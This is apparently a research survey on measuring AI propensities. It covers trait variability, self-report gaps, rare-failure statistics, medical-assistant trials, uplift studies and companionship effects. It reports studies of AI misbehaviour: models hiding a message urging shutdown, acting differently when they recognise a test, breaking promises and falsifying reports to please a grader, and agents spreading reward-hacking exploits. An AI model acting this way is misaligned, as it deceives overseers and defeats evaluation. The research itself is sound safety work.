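The band model gives each system one number per propensity, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether a person's tendencies can be described that way. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed research on traits and found that behaviour in one situation poorly predicted behaviour in another. The correlations rarely exceeded 0.3 or 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation. Mischel concluded that the idea of broad traits was untenable, except possibly for intelligence.

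Other psychologists went further and argued that trivial details of a situation can outweigh character. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. The paper draws on this debate to look for similar effects in AI. Critics have questioned whether such psychology experiments were sound.

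Defenders of traits had two good replies. First, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on situations into correlations and found that they were about as large as the correlations between traits and behavior. In Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks, the correlation was around 0.4. Anyone who dismisses traits because their correlations are this small would have to dismiss situations as well.

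Seymour Epstein replied that behaviour becomes much more consistent when researchers average it over many occasions. If the correlation between any two occasions is 0.3, the standard formula for combining test items gives a correlation of 10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 0.81, between the average of ten occasions and the average of another ten like them. A propensity score from hundreds of items could therefore predict a system's average behaviour well but any single reply poorly. Such a score is good enough for estimating how many patients an assistant will send to hospital in a year, but much less useful for a standard that aims to prevent one disastrous action.

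Mischel did not go back to broad traits, but argued that a person's behaviour varies between situations in a stable pattern. Mischel (2004) calls these patterns "behavioral signatures". Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, gives a small example of what an average leaves out:

| Anxiety | Giving a speech | On a first date | At a funeral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
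| Person 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.3 |

The averages are nearly the same, but anyone choosing a speaker would much prefer the third person. How a person varies across situations can be as important as their average. In a study of Dutch students that Lakey reviews, differences between people's averages accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in the Big Five traits, differences between situations for about 12 percent, and people's individual patterns across situations for another 20 percent.

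Many psychologists now think of a trait as a distribution. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* explains that, under whole trait theory, a person has both an average level of a trait and a typical amount of variation around it. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that stable differences between people typically make up 20 to 40 percent of the variation in Big Five behaviour.

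Variation matters especially in a model with bands. Suppose one system always has a risk aversion of −1, while another has −3 in half its conversations and 1 in the other half. Both average −1, but on the lottery the first always succeeds and the second succeeds only 54 percent of the time. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* acknowledges that two numbers per system might describe a propensity better than one.

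There is evidence that AI tendencies depend on the situation. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a finding that models expressed the same personality prompt differently in four conversational settings. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from AISI, examined "unsanctioned" behaviour, such as when an assistant picking out important Slack messages for a chief executive hides one recommending that the company stop using the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of the situation independently across 11 test environments and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

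They estimated how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, rather than giving each model one score. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts about the same as a rise from 33 to 50 percent, because both roughly double the odds. They argue that changes are more informative than raw rates. If a model rarely interferes with being shut down, it may have little tendency to preserve itself, or it may just be reluctant to interfere with anything people have set up. Testers can learn more by checking whether it interferes more often when doing so would prevent the shutdown.

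Some features affected most models in the same way. Of the clear effects from giving the AI a goal, or from a conflict between its goals and people's, 92 percent were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. The effects of other features varied by model. Adding irrelevant material to the environment made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, with almost no effect on Google's. These are individual patterns of the kind in Lakey's example, and an average over all environments would hide them.

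A capability standard could therefore set a separate band for each situation that matters and require a system to stay within all of them. For the medical assistant, the situations might include a patient who insists that nothing is wrong, one who demands a particular drug, and one who leaves out an important symptom. This takes more testing than a single score would, though a health service checking one product would need far fewer samples than AISI collected.

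## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Even if the medical assistant stays within its band in every situation the testers try, the health service still has to infer that it will behave the same way with patients. Solving a hard problem in an ability test at least proves that a system can solve it, but behaving well in a propensity test doesn't prove that the system will behave well outside the test.

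Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from behaviour in a test. The test must have enough trials to detect the failure, its inputs must resemble what users will send, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the system, not just a learned ability to pass the test.

### Questionnaires

Psychologists often measure tendencies by asking people about themselves, and a questionnaire is easy to give to a language model. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models described their own traits consistently, but these descriptions did not reliably predict what the models did in tasks.

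In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison using STAR, a method that turns questionnaire statements into requests for advice. They began with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped those that could not become advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", and reworded the other 155 as recommendations. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to try to do so.

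A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it in every scenario. Three people checked each scenario, and the researchers discarded any that at least one of them rejected, which left 2,262. To see whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers gave them 100 scenarios paired with the wrong statements. The rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 percent.

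Ten people chose the better action in each scenario. Twenty-five models were then told to recommend one action and answered each scenario 20 times in their own words. Another model sorted the answers. The models also rated their agreement with the original recommendations.

The ratings predicted the advice poorly. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weak evidence by itself, because a 3 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any particular share of scenarios. Stronger evidence is that the ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. For some traits, models even tended to give less of the matching advice when they agreed more strongly with a statement. Taubenfeld and colleagues made the main comparison on scenarios that divided people,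 so that an obviously right answer would not hide a model's tendency.

When at least eight of the ten people agreed, some frontier models recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20 percent of scenarios, and smaller models did so much more often. In one scenario, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking. Where people were evenly divided, each model still gave the same recommendation more than 90 percent of the time on average.

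The sample was only ten people, mostly from Britain and the United States. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, at least eight of ten people will side with the majority about one time in six, so some of the consensus is weaker than it looks. Most models often hedged when they weren't told to pick one action, so these figures apply mainly to users who insist on a clear answer.

Questionnaires written for people may not suit language models, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too often or adding unwanted disclaimers. The models' answers were reliable, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness.

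Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about a specific behaviour just before testing it. For instance, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour averaged 0.40 across three tasks, similar to the correlation between people's intentions and actions. Answers to questions about the Big Five personality traits predicted almost none of the models' behaviour.

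They then put the questions and the task in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The separate conversations are closer to real use, because a patient's conversation will not begin with a questionnaire. In them, the link for sycophancy disappeared, apparently because the earlier answers had influenced the behaviour when both were in the same conversation. For implicit bias, stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes were associated with more stereotyped responses. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

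These correlations come from varying each model's settings and instructions, so they do not show that a questionnaire can identify the better of two products. Kocielnik and colleagues make a reasonable case for asking about specific behaviours, but a health service would have to check the answers against behaviour in separate conversations before relying on them. The sycophancy result suggests that the answers would be useless for predicting how an assistant responds to a patient who insists that nothing is wrong.

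### Rare failures

Watching what a system does avoids the problem with questionnaires, but testers can watch only a limited number of trials. A system that fails with probability *p* on each independent trial completes *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this equals 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so 300 trials without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 1 percent. At a million uses a day, that could mean 10,000 failures daily.

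*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the rule of three, a shortcut medical researchers use. If none of *n* patients has a side effect, the upper limit for its rate is about 3/*n*. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers of trials for the first three rows below. The last row uses the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures per day at a million uses |
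|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. They also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose testers run ten scenarios 30 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the system fails. The 300 runs then count as only ten independent trials, and as many as 26 percent of possible scenarios could cause a failure.

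A clean result is still good evidence about common failures. Kaur considers a developer that says it has halved a failure rate. If the old rate was 1 percent, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the developer is right as if the rate hasn't changed. If the old rate was 0.1 percent, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely, so it is weak evidence for the developer's claim.

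Testers can learn more from a small sample by repeating each query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful output, even when that probability was very small. They found that the highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, so they could fit a line to the ten riskiest queries and forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

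That is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a pass mark. Across all the sample sizes tested, about a third of the forecasts for the worst query were too low. The models date from 2024. The method works only if the test queries come from the same source as users' queries.

### Recognising a test

More trials will not show how a system behaves in use if it recognises every trial as a test and behaves differently as a result. Learner drivers may check their mirrors more often with an examiner in the car, so a thousand driving tests would not show how they drive alone.

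Language models can often tell tests from real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability grows with model size, and that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

The evidence on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal signs of recognising a test. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In other experiments, researchers added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models, and the answers changed little or not at all. Models that mention a test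 often behave more safely, so a safety score may overstate how safely a model will behave in use, though this is not certain for any particular model.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report any remarks that show a model has recognised a test, and to discuss how this might affect the validity of the results. It warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. The Network's guide does not cover tests of propensity, although the problem is especially serious for them.

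A model that never mentions being tested may still be influenced by recognising the test, because its written reasoning need not include everything that influences its answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations during training may make them behave more safely, even when they never mention being tested. A remark about a test does not prove that the result is wrong, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. The number of such remarks can therefore justify investigating a result, but it is a poor basis for correcting the score.

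### Training towards the grader

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intend, but it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, developers can't tell from behaviour alone which of these the model has learned.

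*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking by changing what models believe about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If a model tries to do what the grader rewards, the two copies should behave differently.

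They put these beliefs into the training documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. They gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference often inferred that the others shared it. A model could then do what the grader preferred while trying to please its users.

The researchers used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

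| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Without any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. An evaluator who tested only the copy that expected a reward for honesty would have measured a low rate of broken promises and learned little about how the model behaves with other beliefs. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

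Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader's preferences against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Over 14 coding tests, the late version followed the grader's preferences more than the early one did. When neither party was the grader, the results changed comparatively little between versions. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply become better at absorbing documents.

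To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurements mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. A stronger check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. One of these, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

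The o3 results come from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks and versions of the model without safety training, so they do not show how often the released o3 would break a promise. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, and finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents failed to instil the belief. More capable models may also detect that a belief has been planted.

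Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a good honesty score can depend on what a model believes about the scoring. Under the band model, a reward-seeking system would get the same score as one that behaved well for the intended reason.

### Realistic conversations

One way to make a test resemble use is to build it from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

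Models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in these simulations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. That comparison covers only types of forbidden content, because the difficult prompts test nothing else. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the simulations were right 84 percent of the time.

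The simulations were less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming rewards that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in how tools behaved. They estimate that without these differences, the largest remaining error would be about 2.5-fold.

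A health service with no earlier AI assistant could build its test from messages to its nurse helpline. Outside evaluators can use public collections of conversations, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts. But a representative sample contains few emergencies. If one message in 1,000 describes a stroke, a sample of 3,000 will include about three. The service would also need a separate set of stroke messages, written to look as ordinary as the rest.

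### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8 in this way during training. In about 5 percent of the sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was representing a grader, even though neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

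A sign of this kind might have no effect on behaviour, so the evidence is stronger when researchers change the internal activity and the behaviour changes too. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the representation of the grader changed what the model did and lowered its training score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity during a test, and it behaved as it did with real users. Because they had created the difference themselves, they could check whether the adjustment worked.

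That is good evidence that the method can work, but not that it will find every case in a model whose tendencies were not deliberately planted. A monitor that finds nothing may be set up to detect the wrong pattern, so for now internal evidence is more useful for questioning a good test result than for confirming it. Outside evaluators also need access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models often do not give them.

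### Measuring again after release

After a release, OpenAI can apply the same measurements to real conversations and compare the results with its forecasts. Williams and colleagues discovered the 21-fold error this way. This is the most direct evidence of behaviour in use, and there are enough conversations to reveal much rarer failures. Its weakness is that some users may already have been harmed by the time a failure is found.

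Monitoring also misses any use left out of the data. OpenAI's study excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed the company to use their data. Even when a conversation is included, the transcript may not show the harm. If the medical assistant tells someone with a stroke to rest, the conversation may end there, and the health service would have to check hospital records to learn what happened. Monitoring also may not show whether a model is reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader, so a reward-seeking model might behave well only where it expects to be monitored.

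A health service can limit the harm by first offering the assistant to a few thousand patients, so that nurses can review every conversation and follow up with the patients. After about 3,000 cases without dangerous advice, the service could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 1,000 for patients like those. At a million uses a day, there could still be up to 1,000 dangerous replies daily, so the nurses would have to keep checking samples as the service grew.

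## Qualities that depend on the people and systems around an AI

Nurses can follow up with the assistant's first patients to find out whether they went to hospital when they needed to. No test of the assistant alone could show this, because the outcome also depends on what patients tell it and whether they act on its reply. Helpfulness to a particular person is therefore a quality of the person and the system together. So is deserved trust, which means the person relies on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Dependence develops between a user and a system over weeks or months. When AI agents work together, testers have to measure the whole network.

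A result for any of these qualities holds only for certain users, in a certain setting, over a certain period. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students tried to diagnose written cases, and those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. But members of the public who used language models to work out what was wrong in everyday medical scenarios did worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Advice that suits one person may also not suit another, so it is a drawback that models gave uniform advice in the STAR scenarios where people were evenly divided.

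### Medical advice with people in the loop

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report the experiment with the public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two scenarios. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

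The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

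| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Chose the best course of action, alone | Relevant condition came up in conversations with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the assisted participants succeeded, about 47 percent of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

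The models did worse when they had to rely on participants' descriptions. They named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given the full scenario, but in conversation one came up only about 69 percent of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

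Some of the models' correct suggestions also failed to reach participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so participants picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. The scoring gave credit for any one match, so a participant who copied out every condition in the conversation would have been right about 69 percent of the time.

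Participants were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them better or worse. The scenarios also covered common illnesses, which people may recognise without help. The larger limitation is that the data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best.

### What newer trials found

Newer models still have trouble with incomplete information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives 11 models, including GPT-5.5, the details of a patient's case in stages. The models often gave non-urgent advice when they should have asked for more information, and often rated urgent cases as non-urgent. Much of diagnosis depends on what a doctor learns by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66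 of 80 new patients. Most medical benchmarks skip the questioning because they start from a case that somebody has already put into words.

Developers can improve an AI's results with real users by changing how it conducts the conversation. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of a Google chatbot on 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms, assigning each person a version at random. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the four interviewing versions included that diagnosis in their top five suggestions 72 to 78 percent of the time, significantly more often than the user-led version.

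That is good evidence that a chatbot can get better information from patients by asking for it. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it or did next, and every participant used AI. The trial therefore doesn't show whether people still fail to pick out the right suggestion, or whether they end up better off than they would with a search engine.

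*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that sends its report to a specialist, which avoids patients misreading its suggestions. Patients, doctors and other staff helped to design the chatbot, and the researchers tested it with 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after a session with the chatbot and 4.41 minutes without one, and patients who used it found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Results were much the same whether or not staff helped patients use it. The session took about three and a half minutes, so the chatbot saved time for doctors but not for patients. The trial did not show whether anyone's health improved.

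In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial in Kenya that did measure health. They randomly selected 52 of 103 clinical officers to receive a language model that checked their notes. Clinical officers have three years of training and provide primary care. Across 9,691 patients, the officers with the model wrote better notes and treatment plans than those without it. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0 percent of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the result favoured the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

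One reason may be that the officers often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the experts thought 716 of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Unlike Bean's participants, who could not tell which suggestions to believe, these professionals seem to have trusted the model too little.

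Users can also eliminate a difference in accuracy between models. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people working with an AI search assistant did better than the assistants did alone. The smaller assistants gained most, and the accuracy gap between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models closed. A buyer who chose by the models' own scores would have paid for the larger model without gaining accuracy.

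### Human uplift studies

Most of these trials measure uplift by comparing people who have an AI system with people who do not. Bean's experiment used this design, but the people with AI did worse at naming conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains why the assignment has to be random. If an organisation compares staff who chose to use AI with staff who did not, the first group may have been more motivated to begin with.

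Developers also use uplift studies for standards of danger, for example to find out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The control group is usually allowed the internet but not AI, which is hard to enforce. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that search engines now include AI, that participants can use a commercial chatbot at home after a session, and that participants who know each other may share what they learn. These all make the two groups more alike, so the measured uplift will tend to be too small, making the model look safer than it is.

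The studies are expensive as well. Suppose 20 percent of novices can do a laboratory task without AI and 30 percent can do it with AI. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers need about 290 people in each group, all of whom need supervision and a laboratory bench. Earlier hands-on laboratory studies mostly involved ten people or fewer, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the largest public trial of this kind.

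*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues from a small pilot that researchers should stop pursuing statistical power and instead describe in detail how people use the AI, because regulators are not looking for a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions are useful for designing safeguards. But developers still have to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and observing ten people cannot settle that question when the model is close to the threshold.

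Results also become outdated quickly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift. In a study published in 2026, 57 novices working on computer-based tasks were 4.16 times as accurate with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. The tasks were different, so the two results do not measure a trend, but the first does not justify reassuring the public about a current model. Even the second study used models from 2025, and Bean's results appeared 16 months after the last participant had finished.

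A developer that launches a model a week or two after outside testing has no time for a trial like this. The developer could run the trial on an earlier version and argue that the new model is similar, but that argument is weak if the new model asks more questions or writes more persuasively. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to fix the model version during a study and to treat each finding as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

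### Weeks and months of use

Some effects take longer than a single session to appear. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions. The warmest version's replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and expressions of personal interest in the user, while the coldest version's replies were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned versions to 2,028 UK adults, who talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

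After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sign of attachment grew over the month. Yet the warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

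For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. In a separate trial, people who talked to a warm version only once were no keener on AI companionship a month later. A developer that relied on ratings from single conversations would therefore have chosen a warm version and missed the attachment. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect the preferences they train on from single conversations.

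This experiment shows cause and effect, but its participants were volunteers talking to a model that the researchers had picked. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start.

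The association is small. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through less time with people. The same follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being, so people may have turned to a chatbot because they had become lonely. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not take part in the follow-up, and they may have fared differently.

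Individuals also differ in how dependent they become on an AI. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that participants shifted substantially towards preferring AI for talking about personal issues, even those who could choose any topic. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent. The average level of dependence can therefore look harmless even if a few people are harmed.

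Repeated use may affect how people see an AI more than the personalization features developers worry about. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about relationships every day for five days. Some versions had access to earlier conversations or the user's answers to a personal questionnaire, and others had no information about the user. How close people felt to the AI and how competent they thought it was changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had.

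It is also unclear how much of the advice people act on. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had some of their 2,302 UK participants discuss health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three quarters of them later said they had followed its advice, but their long-term well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted casually. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants in a lottery for £97 decided how much of the prize they would give to charity. They preferred advice from ChatGPT to advice from a person, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Some people who say they followed advice might have done the same thing without it, so a measure of trust should record what people do, ideally when acting on the advice requires them to give something up.

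### Reading people and being good for them

Testers can use marked examples to score an AI's ability to notice that somebody is lonely, anxious or about to give up, and the OECD's social interaction scale describes levels of this ability. A high score doesn't show that people are better off for having been understood, because a system that recognises loneliness could encourage the user to ring a friend or use the same insight to keep the user talking.

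Expressing empathy convincingly does not guarantee good care either. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The best models scored 2.16 for expressed empathy, compared with 1.22 for the experts. But on objective measures of clinical competence, the experts outscored the strongest medical model by an average of 37 percentage points.

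*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tests the link more directly. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The researchers used several methods to raise models' scores on theory-of-mind benchmarks, then tried the models on nine kinds of task involving users. Higher scores did not reliably make the interactions better.

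### Agents in groups

The other party in an interaction can also be an AI system. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests for it was faulty and would fail a correct solution. The instructions forbade agents from getting around the tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that would fail or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test required.

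Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents from the same model in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' work, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work. An evaluator who tested the model only on its own would have reported a low tendency to cheat, which would have been badly wrong for a team whose record contained an accepted cheat.

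Rejecting cheats did not always keep later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They had learned a method that worked on the faulty test. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 percent compared with 32 percent). A fresh agent that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39 percent of the time, so most of this effect did not outlast the conversation.

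In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats three rounds later from 30 to 12 percent. In a separate experiment with teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the record already showed it as accepted.

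The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all used one kind of programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

Cheating can also start without anyone planting it. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

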